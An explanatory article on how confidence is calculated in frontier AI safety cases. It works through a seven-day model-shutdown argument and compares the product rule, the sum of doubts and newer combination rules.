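# Confidence propagation in AI safety cases: Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory compared with simple arithmetic

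## What does it mean to put a number on confidence in a safety case?

A safety case sets out an organised argument, backed by evidence, for why a particular use of a system is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written them for decades, and developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have now taken up the idea. The conclusion is usually an unqualified statement, such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Whoever approves the deployment will want to know how confident to be in that conclusion, and confidence propagation expresses this as a number. Assessors judge how likely the basic pieces of the argument are to be true, and a calculation rule combines those judgements into a level of confidence in the conclusion. Different rules need different inputs and can give very different answers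 for the same argument.

### Where safety cases came from

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that sets the conditions under which the case holds. The developer must not only list the tests the system passed but also explain why passing them shows that it is safe enough. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Usually the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides.

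Industrial accidents did much to spread the use of safety cases. *Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, traces the concept to Britain's Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 and its wider adoption to the accidents at the Flixborough chemical plant in 1974 and at Seveso in Italy in 1976. In July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that regulation should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). British defence procurement adopted the requirement in 1996.

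A shift from prescriptive to goal-based regulation lay behind these episodes. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) describes this shift across six British industries. Prescriptive regulation requires a company to show that it followed the rules, while goal-based regulation requires it to show that it met a goal set by the authority, using whatever methods suit its technology. Critics thought the prescriptive style produced paperwork without understanding and slowed down innovative industries. Safety cases have also been criticised because they can become box-ticking, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of their effectiveness.

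Safety cases appeal in AI because they are flexible. In car electronics, the ISO 26262 standard sets how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no equivalent, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, so developers must decide for themselves how much is enough. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a research programme on safety cases in 2024, reasoning that developers take different approaches and need arguments that fit their own systems. It noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included something similar in their plans for more capable models. By late 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework provided for review of a safety case before deployment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

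### The seven-day shutdown argument

A small argument about taking a model offline, based on *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), shows how the parts of a safety case fit together. The paper provides a template for arguing that a model adds no unacceptable cyber risk. The template separates conventional cyberattacks, which a developer can list and test for, from novel ones, which nobody can list in advance. For novel attacks, it relies on the developer to monitor for new threats after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and keep an emergency protocol for withdrawing the model.

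Barrett and colleagues turned this into a claim with deadlines. They use hypothetical details and do not present the result as a strong argument. The argument is structured as follows.

| Part | Statement | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Parent claim | The developer detects a novel AI-enabled attack and takes the model offline within seven days | The three subclaims and the joining sideclaim |
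| Joining sideclaim | The three activities follow one another without delay | An assessor's judgement |
| Detection subclaim | Incident monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | Evidence about monitoring, with its own sideclaim |
| Revision subclaim | The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | Evidence about the revision protocol, with its own sideclaim |
| Removal subclaim | The model goes offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false | Successful tests of the emergency protocol, with a sideclaim that the tests represent real conditions |

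A parent claim is a claim that other claims, called its subclaims, directly support. An argument step is the inference from the subclaims to the parent. In this step, the deadlines of one, five and one days add up to exactly seven, which leaves no slack. If the finished revision sat in an inbox over a weekend, the developer could meet each deadline and still miss the overall one. The joining sideclaim covers that gap. A sideclaim is a condition that must hold for the step to be justified. Logically it is another premise, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, list it separately because the remaining doubt about an argument often lies in such conditions.

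The sideclaims lower in the argument connect evidence to claims. A successful drill of the emergency protocol shows that staff can withdraw the model during a drill, but it supports a claim about a real emergency only if the drill resembled one.

The argument can be drawn as a tree with the parent claim at the top. Its seven leaves are the points where the argument stops and an assessor has to supply a judgement. They are what each of the three bodies of evidence shows, the three sideclaims attached to that evidence, and the joining sideclaim. The seven-day claim is itself a subclaim in a larger tree, where it matters because of a neighbouring claim about damage. Barrett and colleagues have the developer observe that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion of loss in the seven days after its detection, and infer that an AI-enabled one would not either. Engineers call this kind of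 step a substitution, because it replaces a claim about something measured with a claim about something useful. The shutdown step is a decomposition, which splits a claim into parts.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the tree. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, distinguish three kinds, all of which apply to the shutdown argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. For example, attackers have sometimes exploited software flaws for long periods before anyone noticed, which is direct evidence against detection within a day. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the discovery that the drill records were incomplete. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. The emergency protocol might pass every drill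 and still fail in a real emergency because executives under commercial pressure decline to use it. Goemans and colleagues list that incentive among the defeaters in their template.

### Soundness and confidence

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses two terms from logic to assess an argument. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The shutdown step is valid because the three subclaims and the joining sideclaim together guarantee the seven-day claim. For the step to be sound, monitoring must actually catch attacks within a day, and the other premises must also be true. Nobody can know this for certain, so Bloomfield and Rushby ask for "indefeasible" belief in the premises, meaning support so thorough that no credible new information would change the decision. Their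 method, Assurance 2.0, requires this check and a search for defeaters before any number is assigned.

Goodenough and colleagues treat safety arguments as defeasible rather than deductive, meaning that the premises can all be true and the conclusion false, because the list of possible exceptions is never complete. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that such a step has a gap, and that the author should find the missing subclaim or sideclaim and write it down. The disagreement affects the arithmetic because the assessor needs a further number, for the strength of the step itself, if the premises only make the parent claim likely. If they guarantee it, any doubt about the parent claim has to come from doubt about the premises.

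Soundness, however, is pass or fail. If a sound case had less testing behind it, the argument might remain sound, but a reader would have good reason to be less sure of the conclusion. Confidence can vary by degree to reflect this. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence in a claim as the assessor's subjective probability that the claim is true, and doubt as one minus that probability. A confidence of 0.9 means that the assessor thinks the claim is nine times as likely to be true as false. The number is a judgement, which test results can inform, rather than a direct measurement.

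"Confidence" could also mean how well the evidence justifies the claim, which can differ from how probable the claim is. An assessor who puts the probability at 0.90 before opening the test report and 0.91 afterwards has high confidence, but very little of it comes from the report. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also look at measures of the weight of evidence. One, due to Keynes, is the logarithm of P(C | E) / P(C), where P(C) is the probability of the claim before the evidence and P(C | E) is the probability after it. With base-ten logarithms, moving from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 0.26, and moving from 0.90 to 0.91 scores about 0.005. These measures help an assessor decide whether to accept a piece of evidence at all, but the plain probability is then passed up the tree.

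People disagree about whether to use numbers, and Bloomfield and Rushby offer an anecdote for each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious but unquantified concerns about seals in cold weather.

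### Probability inside the claim

A claim can itself contain a probability, which is easy to confuse with confidence in the claim. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sunshine all day tomorrow. Such predictions have failed one time in twenty, so listeners can be 95% confident in this one. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is. If the forecast had been "a 70% chance of sun", the 70% would be part of the claim about the weather, and confidence in the forecast would still be a separate figure.

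A claim in a safety case can itself contain a probability, such as "the yearly chance of catastrophic harm is below 1 in 10,000". Confidence is then the probability that this claim is true. A developer can raise confidence by weakening the claim. "The system poses no cyber risk" will attract low confidence, while a claim that allows for some risk is easier to believe. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold for their top claim because they thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate numerical ones for frontier AI. When a decision needs an explicit probability of failure, Bloomfield and Rushby advise stating it in the claim and arguing for it there.

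An invented example shows why both figures matter. Suppose that an assessor is 95% confident in the 1-in-10,000 claim, and that if the claim is wrong the true chance of harm is 1 in 100. The assessor's overall chance of harm is then at most

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595,

or about 6 in 10,000. Most of that comes from the 5% doubt. The calculation also needed a figure that appears in neither the claim nor the confidence, which is how bad things are if the claim is false.

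This distinction resembles an older one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, such as how many sensors will fail during a mission, while epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the world, such as whether the evidence for some property is conclusive. In the shutdown argument, the hour at which an attack begins is a matter of chance, but the developer may not know whether the monitoring can recognise an unfamiliar attack. More testing reduces that ignorance, but the developer would have to change the system to reduce the role of chance, perhaps by staffing it round the clock. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an author could state the randomness in the claim and use the confidence figure only for the ignorance. Even so, a single probability can hide the difference between the two, since an assessor may give 0.5 both to a fair coin landing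 heads and to a claim about which there is no information.

### The propagation problem

The claims in the template of Goemans and colleagues are binary, so a claim with adequate support counts as true. They proposed that later work should attach probabilities to the claims and propagate them through the structure. Probabilities for the seven leaves are not enough to give one for the seven-day claim, because they do not determine how the leaves combine. All seven must hold for the argument to go through, so the argument can be no more certain than its least certain leaf. How much less certain it is depends on whether the leaves tend to fail together. If one overstretched team runs both the monitoring and the removal, a single staffing crisis could undermine both, so the two doubts overlap. They overlap less if separate teams do the work. Elsewhere in a safety case, two supports may back each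 other up, as when either of two monitoring feeds would be enough to catch an attack. Confidence in the claim they support should then be higher than confidence in either one alone. The number of leaves also matters. With the simple rules that Barrett and colleagues tried, 95% confidence in the seven-day claim requires about 99.3% in every leaf.

Simple arithmetic multiplies the confidences or adds up the doubts. A Bayesian network uses tables of conditional probabilities, which give the probability of each claim for every combination of values of the things it depends on. Dempster-Shafer theory assigns weight to sets of possibilities, so an assessor with little information can leave some weight uncommitted between true and false.

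The choice among these methods depends on the judgements they require, the computation needed to turn those judgements into a result, their transparency, and the stakes of the decision. A method is of little use if it requires judgements that no assessor can supply, and a reviewer who cannot retrace the calculation has to take the answer on trust. A rough figure may be enough for a team deciding which test to run next on a low-risk product. A decision to release a model that could contribute to mass harm relies far more on the number, if the number can be relied on at all.

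## How do the product rule and the sum of doubts work?

The simplest ways to calculate confidence in a parent claim from confidence in its supports use only multiplication or addition. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed two such rules in *Assurance 2.0*, and Barrett and colleagues later tried both on the shutdown argument. Both rules apply when the parent claim depends on all of its supports, so that one false support is enough to make the argument step fail. A sideclaim counts as a support.

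### Where the rules come from

Suppose that a step has two supports, A and B, and that an assessor has confidence 0.9 in A and 0.8 in B. The chance that both are true is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A is true. This equation, the chain rule, always holds. If A and B are independent, learning that A is true would not change the assessor's confidence in B, so P(B | A) is simply P(B) and the answer is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With n independent supports, whose confidences are c₁ to cₙ, the same reasoning gives the product rule:

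confidence in parent = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

The sum of doubts starts from the ways in which the step can fail. Picture 100 equally likely futures, with A false in 10 of them and B false in 20. At least one support is false in 30 futures at most, because adding 10 and 20 covers every future with a failure and counts twice any future in which both fail. Both supports are therefore true in at least 70. If d₁ to dₙ are the doubts in the supports, then

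doubt in parent ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ,

and confidence in the parent is at least one minus that sum. When the doubts add up to more than 1 the formula gives a negative number, and the assessor records zero.

This limit holds however the failures are related. If A and B never fail in the same future, there are 30 bad futures and the confidence is 0.70. If the failures are independent, they coincide in 2 futures out of 100, which leaves 28 bad futures and a confidence of 0.72, the product rule's answer. If A fails only in futures where B also fails, there are 20 bad futures and the confidence is 0.80. The sum of doubts gives the lowest of these confidences, known as the Fréchet lower bound. Guaranteeing a higher confidence requires knowing something about how the failures are related. When supports tend to fail together, the product rule understates the chance that they all hold.

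Barrett and colleagues instead write that the doubts add up exactly when the failures are independent, and that both rules assume independence. Neither statement is right for the sum of doubts. Independent failures sometimes coincide, as in the 2 futures above, so adding the doubts overstates the total. The sum is exact only if the failures exclude one another. That is a strong form of dependence, because learning that one support had failed would tell the assessor that the other had not. As a lower limit on confidence, the rule needs no assumption about dependence. The slip does not affect their calculations, but it could lead a reader to drop the sum of doubts when one team runs both monitoring and removal, which is the case where the product is hardest to defend.

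The sum of doubts requires a deductive step, meaning one whose supports guarantee the parent claim. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby mistakenly reversed this requirement and recommended the rule for steps that are not deductive, which need a further doubt for the inference itself. In the project presentation *Confidence Measures for Assurance Cases in CLARISSA*, Rushby (2022) applied the rule only to arguments that had already passed a check for soundness.

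Both rules can also underestimate confidence in a parent claim, because they estimate the chance that all its supports hold, and the claim can be true even when one of them is false. Suppose monitoring took two days to detect an attack, and the developer then revised the safety case in three days and withdrew the model in one. The detection subclaim would be false, but the model would still be offline within the seven days.

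### The shutdown argument in numbers

Barrett and colleagues gave each of the seven leaves an invented confidence. The table shows these values and the results of applying the two rules to them.

| Support | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the attached sideclaim | Product rule | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| Revision within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
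| Removal within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Joining sideclaim (no delay between activities) | 0.8, by direct judgement | none | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Parent claim: offline within seven days** | | | **0.174** | **0** |

The product rule multiplies the confidence in the three subclaims, 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.218, and then multiplies by 0.8 for the joining sideclaim, which gives 0.174. Barrett and colleagues report this as 0.17 in one place and 0.2 in another. The sum of doubts adds the doubts in the seven leaves, 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5, and subtracts the total from one. The result is −0.5, so the assessor records zero. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example in December 2025, taking 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56 as given and leaving out the joining sideclaim. The doubts then add up to 0.52 + 0.19 + 0.44 = 1.15, so the result is still zero.

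A result of zero means that these figures alone do not guarantee any confidence in the seven-day claim, not that the claim is false or that the assessor thinks it is. Depending on how the failures overlap, the chance that all seven leaves hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, which is the confidence in the weakest leaf. The product rule gives one value in that range, which is justified only if the leaves are independent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that the activities are independent. Monitoring, revision and removal may draw on the same budget, staff and research, and the decision to withdraw the model depends on what the monitoring finds.

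Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way to keep the product without assuming independence. By the chain rule, the chance that all three subclaims hold is

P(detection) × P(revision | detection) × P(removal | detection and revision).

They point out that the subclaims are already close to this form. The five days for revision start at detection, and the day for removal starts when the top-level safety claim becomes false. If the assessor's figures are conditional in this sense, multiplying them gives an exact result.

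This is a sensible reading of the subclaims, but it requires the 0.56 for removal to mean confidence in removal given that detection and revision have both gone to plan. An assessor who considered only whether the emergency protocol works would probably have given a lower figure, to allow for weeks when the whole organisation is struggling. Using conditional confidences can change the result substantially. In a separate example from Bloomfield and Rushby, three subclaims have confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Multiplying them gives 0.612, and the sum of doubts gives 0.55. If the assessor would raise the second figure to 0.89 on learning that the first subclaim is true, and the third to 0.95 on learning that the first two are, the chain rule gives 0.761.

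The product rule can help to decide what to work on next, even when nobody trusts the total. Barrett and colleagues suppose that the developer could answer one of two objections. Answering the objection that attackers often go unnoticed would raise confidence in the detection evidence from 0.6 to 0.85, and the total from 0.17 to 0.25. Answering the objection that executives may decline to use the emergency protocol would raise confidence in the removal evidence from 0.8 to 0.9, and the total only to 0.20. On these invented figures, work on detection would raise the total more. Under the sum of doubts, the doubts would still add up to 1.25 or 1.4, so both totals would be negative and rounded up to zero. The assessor could tell the two options apart only by looking at the totals before rounding.

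### How certain each leaf has to be

Barrett and colleagues also ran the calculation backwards. They asked how confident an assessor would have to be in each of the seven leaves to have 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. No leaf can be below 0.95, and if one were exactly 0.95, the other six would have to be certain. Spreading the doubt evenly keeps the highest requirement as low as possible. If every leaf has confidence p, the sum of doubts requires

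1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 0.99286,

and the product rule requires

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.99270.

Under either rule, each leaf needs about 99.3% confidence, or a doubt of roughly 1 in 140. That might be attainable for a leaf about what a test recorded, but it is much harder to see how anyone could be that sure that executives would withdraw a profitable model within a day. The seven-day claim is also only a small part of a full safety case. A tree with four levels of steps, each with three subclaims and a sideclaim, has 256 leaves. With 99% confidence in every leaf, the product rule gives 7.6% for the top claim and the sum of doubts gives zero. For the top claim to reach 95%, each leaf would need about 99.98%.

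Barrett and colleagues caution that the 99.3% requirement applies to an argument in which every part is necessary and the parts are independent. They expect the requirement might be lower if several different lines of argument supported the same claim, or if the claim stated a probability.

The two rules gave very different results for the original leaf values but almost the same requirement here. The reason is that they differ only in how they handle joint failures. If n independent leaves each have a small doubt d, multiplying out the product gives

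(1 − d)ⁿ = 1 − nd + [n(n − 1)/2]d² − …

The first two terms are the sum of doubts. The third corrects for pairs of leaves that fail together, which the sum counts twice. Seven leaves form 21 pairs, so with a doubt of 0.01 in each leaf, the correction is 21 × 0.0001, or about 0.002. With a doubt of 0.1 in each leaf, it is 0.21, and the later terms also start to matter.

| Confidence in each of seven leaves | Sum of doubts | Product rule | If all seven leaves fail only together |
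|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The last column limits what we can conclude from the agreement between the two rules. At 0.99 confidence per leaf, both leave a doubt of about 7%, but the doubt would be 1% if a single underlying problem accounted for every possible failure. When confidence in the leaves is high, the choice between these two rules is unimportant, but whether the leaves share a cause of failure can still matter a good deal.

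### Why a more thorough case scores worse

Under either rule, the result for the top claim depends only on the leaves, because a product of products is just a longer product, and likewise for sums. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby pointed out two awkward consequences. Rearranging an argument doesn't change confidence in the top claim if the leaves keep their values, and removing any branch that carries some doubt raises that confidence.

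In the shutdown argument, the product is 0.218 without the joining sideclaim and 0.174 with it, so an author who never thought about delays between the activities would report a figure a quarter higher than one who did. If a reviewer then added a sideclaim that staff on call at night have the access they need to withdraw the model, with a confidence of 0.95, the product would fall to 0.165. Part of each fall is legitimate, because the earlier figure left out a real worry and was too high. But this makes cases by different authors hard to compare, because an author who looks less hard for gaps tends to get a higher score.

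Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the leaves do not keep their values when an argument changes. Unless a branch was redundant, the parent claim is no longer guaranteed once the branch is removed, so the author must repair the argument and an assessor must judge it afresh. Their example is DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. At its stricter levels, developers write both high-level and low-level requirements, and argue from the code to the low-level ones and from there to the high-level ones. At a more lenient level, they may argue directly from the code to the high-level requirements. The longer route has more leaves, but each step is easier to believe. With invented numbers, two steps at 0.97 each give 0.94, which is better than a single step at 0.90. This reply is fair, but it relies on the assessor to raise the figures by enough. Two steps at 0.94 each would give only 0.88, so the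 more careful argument would score lower than the single step.

Both rules have a similar difficulty with corroborating evidence. Barrett and colleagues imagine a developer who monitors both dark-web chat groups and shared feeds from companies' security teams. If the safety case lists the second source as one more required support, both rules lower confidence instead of raising it, because neither can represent a claim that either source could support on its own.

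Both rules also treat all supports as equally important. Barrett and colleagues suggest that detection may matter more than the other two activities, because early warning gives the developer time to plan a different response. But a doubt of 0.2 about detection lowers overall confidence exactly as much as a doubt of 0.2 about revision. The size of a failure makes no difference either. The removal subclaim is false whether the developer misses the deadline by an hour or refuses to withdraw the model at all, although refusing could do far more harm.

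### Adjusting the result by hand

Rushby and Bloomfield knew that the rules' results could look wrong and let assessors correct them. Rushby let assessors raise or lower the doubt in a step backed by an especially weak or strong theory, meaning an established account of, for example, what a given kind of testing shows. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the step's confidence by a correction factor. If confidence in a subclaim is 0.8, confidence in its sideclaim is 0.9 and the factor is 0.95, confidence in the parent is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684. Their software also lets users override a claim's calculated value.

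A factor below one can represent the strength of a step that is not fully deductive. Factors above one are harder to justify. They could represent the chance that the parent claim is true even though a support has failed, as in the case where detection took two days, but then the assessor should estimate that chance directly. Raising the shutdown result from 0.174 to 0.5 would take a factor of nearly 2.9, and the argument gives no basis for choosing that number. If the sum of doubts gives a confidence of zero, no factor can raise it.

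Barrett and colleagues call these adjustments ad hoc and subjective, and worry that they make assessments harder to reproduce or compare. They propose limiting the adjustments, making the procedure for them more explicit, or at least requiring a written justification for each one. Those measures would let a reviewer see where the assessor had used judgement. They would not help much with a large case, where the assessor might have to correct dozens of steps and the final figure would depend more on the corrections than on the rule.

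### From default rules to special cases

Bloomfield and Rushby came to expect less of the two rules over five years. In 2020 they presented the product rule as the natural result of insisting on deductive steps, and suggested a Bayesian network for any step whose subclaims are not independent. They described confidence as a "weakest link" phenomenon and advised developers to aim for a similar, high level of confidence in every claim. They also recommended trying exaggerated values on unfinished arguments, such as 95% for strong claims and 5% for weak ones, to find where more work would matter most.

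By 2022 Rushby had made the sum of doubts a secondary measure, behind logical soundness, and ruled it out as a basis for overall decisions. Assessors were to use it to track the strong and weak parts of an argument, compare arguments for systems that need different levels of assurance, and help judge the remaining risks. Bloomfield's *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No Go Decision* (2024) still listed the rule, but only for exploring trade-offs, not for reaching a verdict. Later that year Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that the absolute values "carry little significance". Barrett and colleagues knew of that warning but still chose the method, and they thought such simple arithmetic could be useful in low-stakes analyses.

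In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby said of both rules that they "no longer recommend them for general use". Confidence at the top of the tree was always very low, and the shape of the argument barely affected it. In hindsight, they attributed this to a mismatch between logic and probability. Logic treats all subclaims alike because it requires only that each one be true. But an author may have split a claim for different reasons. The subclaims might cover separate circumstances, or they might address the same circumstance in different ways, in which case confidence could reasonably increase further up the tree.

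For a deductive step, the sum of doubts still gives a minimum confidence that is guaranteed under any dependence between the leaves. This minimum is informative when there are few leaves and the assessor has good grounds for high confidence in each. It might then be 0.93, for example, rather than zero, which is a true minimum for every claim. The product also remains exact where the figures really are conditional on one another. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore keep it for steps like the shutdown argument, in which each activity builds on the one before. For other steps, they now choose a formula according to how the subclaims are related.

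## Which arithmetic rule fits which kind of argument step?

Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method has separate formulas for subclaims that provide independent lines of support, cover separate parts of a problem, are nested, or are sequential. The assessor must first decide which relationship holds. They published a revised version of the method in March 2026 and say it requires no background in probabilistic analysis.

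### Confidence as concerns eliminated

Most of the formulas are justified by picturing a rectangle that contains every scenario the assessor considers possible, given what the safety case assumes about the system and its use. Each scenario's area is its subjective probability, so the whole rectangle has an area of 1. At the start, all of it counts as concern, meaning scenarios in which the parent claim is false. Each subclaim covers the area of the concerns it eliminates. That area is the confidence the subclaim provides, and the area that no subclaim covers is the remaining doubt.

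With two subclaims, A and B, the covered area is

confidence from A + confidence from B − overlap,

because adding the two areas counts the overlap twice. The rules for independent, separate and nested support all follow from this expression and differ only in how much overlap they assume.

The assessor combines confidence in the subclaims, then multiplies the result by confidence in the sideclaim. By the chain rule, this is correct if the truth of the sideclaim doesn't affect confidence in the subclaims, which Bloomfield and Rushby expect is usually the case. In one of their examples, a subclaim is that tests reached a certain level of coverage, and the sideclaim is that the testers measured coverage on the executable program rather than its source code. Measuring it on the source code would invalidate the inference, but the coverage figure would still be correct.

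### Independent lines of support

The example that Bloomfield and Rushby use for independent support concerns aircraft software. The parent claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging code that a fault might activate. Testing gives 95% confidence in this. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, static analysis eliminates 90% of the concerns in every part of the rectangle, including the 5% that testing left uncovered. The remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence rises to 99.5%. This is the product of doubts:

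doubt in parent = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ.

The rule can represent the corroborating evidence that the older rules handled poorly in the shutdown argument. Barrett and colleagues had asked for a similar "confidence-building block" for evidence that relies on sufficiently different mechanisms. Suppose dark-web chat groups alone would give 60% confidence that monitoring detects attacks in time, and shared feeds from security teams alone would give 50%. If the two sources are independent, the combined confidence is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Replacing 0.6 with 0.8 raises the product for the whole shutdown argument from 0.174 to 0.232. If both sources miss the same attacks, the figures should stay at 0.6 and 0.174.

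Doubt about the sideclaim can undo the gain from adding a second method. In the unreachable-code example, the sideclaim is that testing and static analysis are diverse and independent enough. With 90% confidence in that, the result is 0.995 × 0.90, or about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is doubtful, but the calculation makes the second method look harmful, because testing alone gave 95%.

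That result is too low. If the sideclaim is false only because the two methods share weaknesses, the assessor still has the 95% from testing. Allowing for both possibilities gives

0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.9905,

or about 99%. Multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim is right when a false sideclaim would leave the parent claim with no support at all. If some support would remain, the multiplication gives only a minimum.

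### Separate parts of a problem

Authors also split a claim by hazard, component or operating condition. Each subclaim then deals with its own part of the rectangle, so the covered areas do not overlap. For a system that faces two hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby divide the possibilities into hazard 1 alone, hazard 2 alone, and everything else, which includes both hazards at once. The sideclaim is that these parts do not overlap and leave nothing out.

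The assessor gives each part a weight, which is its share of the total concern, and judges confidence within that part only. The parent's confidence is the weighted average:

confidence in parent = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ.

In their example, the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the confidences are 90%, 95% and 80%. The average is

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905.

With 99% confidence in the sideclaim, it falls to 0.896. If all the weights are equal, the rule is simply the arithmetic mean.

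Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013) had earlier matched the rule to the type of argument in *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*. They sorted arguments in much the same way, although they combined the figures with Dempster-Shafer theory. Their example is a system with ten safety requirements. If engineers both test and formally verify all ten, the two methods are alternatives. If they verify requirements 1 to 3 and test 4 to 10, the methods cover separate parts, with weights of 3 and 7. If they verify 1 to 4 and test 4 to 10, requirement 4 has both kinds of support, so it gets its own weight.

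### Nested and sequential support

Sometimes one subclaim eliminates only concerns that another has already eliminated. It then adds nothing, and confidence in the parent is that of the stronger subclaim:

confidence in parent = max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for nested arguments in themselves, but they keep the rule as a cautious option for an assessor who has several lines of support and cannot defend assuming they are independent. In the unreachable-code example, the rule would give 95%.

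When subclaims build on one another, like the three activities in the shutdown argument, the assessor still has to use the chain of conditional probabilities. The assessor cannot add the areas that the subclaims cover, because a working removal procedure does not help if monitoring never detects the attack.

### The same subclaims under seven rules

Bloomfield and Rushby apply all the rules to the earlier example of three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. The table lists their results in order, before they are multiplied by any confidence in a sideclaim.

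| How the subclaims relate | Rule | Confidence in parent |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All necessary and independent | Product rule | 0.612 |
| All necessary, each building on the last | Chain of conditional probabilities | 0.761 |
| Separate parts with equal weights | Arithmetic mean | 0.85 |
| Separate parts weighted 50%, 30% and 20% | Weighted average | 0.865 |
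| Nested | Maximum | 0.9 |
| Independent lines of support | Product of doubts | 0.997 |

The inputs differ slightly between rows. The chain uses the conditional figures of 0.89 and 0.95 for the second and third subclaims, while the averages treat the three figures as confidence within each part. The weighted average also contains a small error. The sum Bloomfield and Rushby print gives the 30% weight to the subclaim at 0.8, which produces 0.86, but their stated answer of 0.865 requires that weight to go to the subclaim at 0.85.

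These differences are minor compared with the effect of choosing a different rule. Doubt about the parent ranges from 45% to 0.3% depending on the rule, a factor of 150. If a decision required 95% confidence, the step would pass under the product of doubts and fail under every other rule.

### Can a parent be more certain than its weakest subclaim?

The Fréchet bounds provide a way to test these results. They give the range of possible probabilities when an assessor knows how likely each statement is but not how the statements depend on one another. For the chance that all of them are true, the range is

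max(0, c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(c₁, …, cₙ).

For the chance that at least one is true, it is

max(c₁, …, cₙ) ≤ P(at least one true) ≤ min(1, c₁ + … + cₙ).

With the three subclaims from the table, the ranges are as follows.

| | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are true | 0.55 | 0.612 | 0.80 |
| At least one is true | 0.90 | 0.997 | 1 |

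If a parent claim is true only when all three subclaims are, it cannot be more likely than the least likely subclaim, so its probability is at most 0.8. Four of the seven rules (both averages, the maximum and the product of doubts) give higher results, which are impossible for such a claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby knowingly depart from the usual link between logic and probability. Their logical check still requires every subclaim to be true, but they calculate confidence from the total area that the subclaims cover, which in logic would correspond to at least one subclaim being true. The result measures the share of concerns that the subclaims together remove, not the chance that every subclaim is true.

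A parent claim can be true even when one of its subclaims is false, so this is not necessarily a contradiction. For example, a program can be free of unreachable code even if the static analysis was faulty. The 95% and the 90% are two assessments of the same claim, one based on the test results and the other on the static analysis. An assessor who has seen both sets of evidence can reasonably be more confident than someone who has seen only one. The share-of-concerns reading therefore makes sense for independent or nested support if each line of evidence could justify belief in the parent on its own.

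An average fits when only one part of the problem matters on any given occasion. Suppose that novel attacks fall into three kinds, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of those the developer expects, and that the developer is 90%, 95% and 80% confident that monitoring will detect attacks of each kind. The chance of detecting the next attack is then 90.5%, by the law of total probability. But the detection subclaim in the shutdown argument is that monitoring detects *every* novel attack, which requires it to work for all three kinds. The chance of that is between 65% and 80%, so using the average here would overstate confidence by at least ten percentage points.

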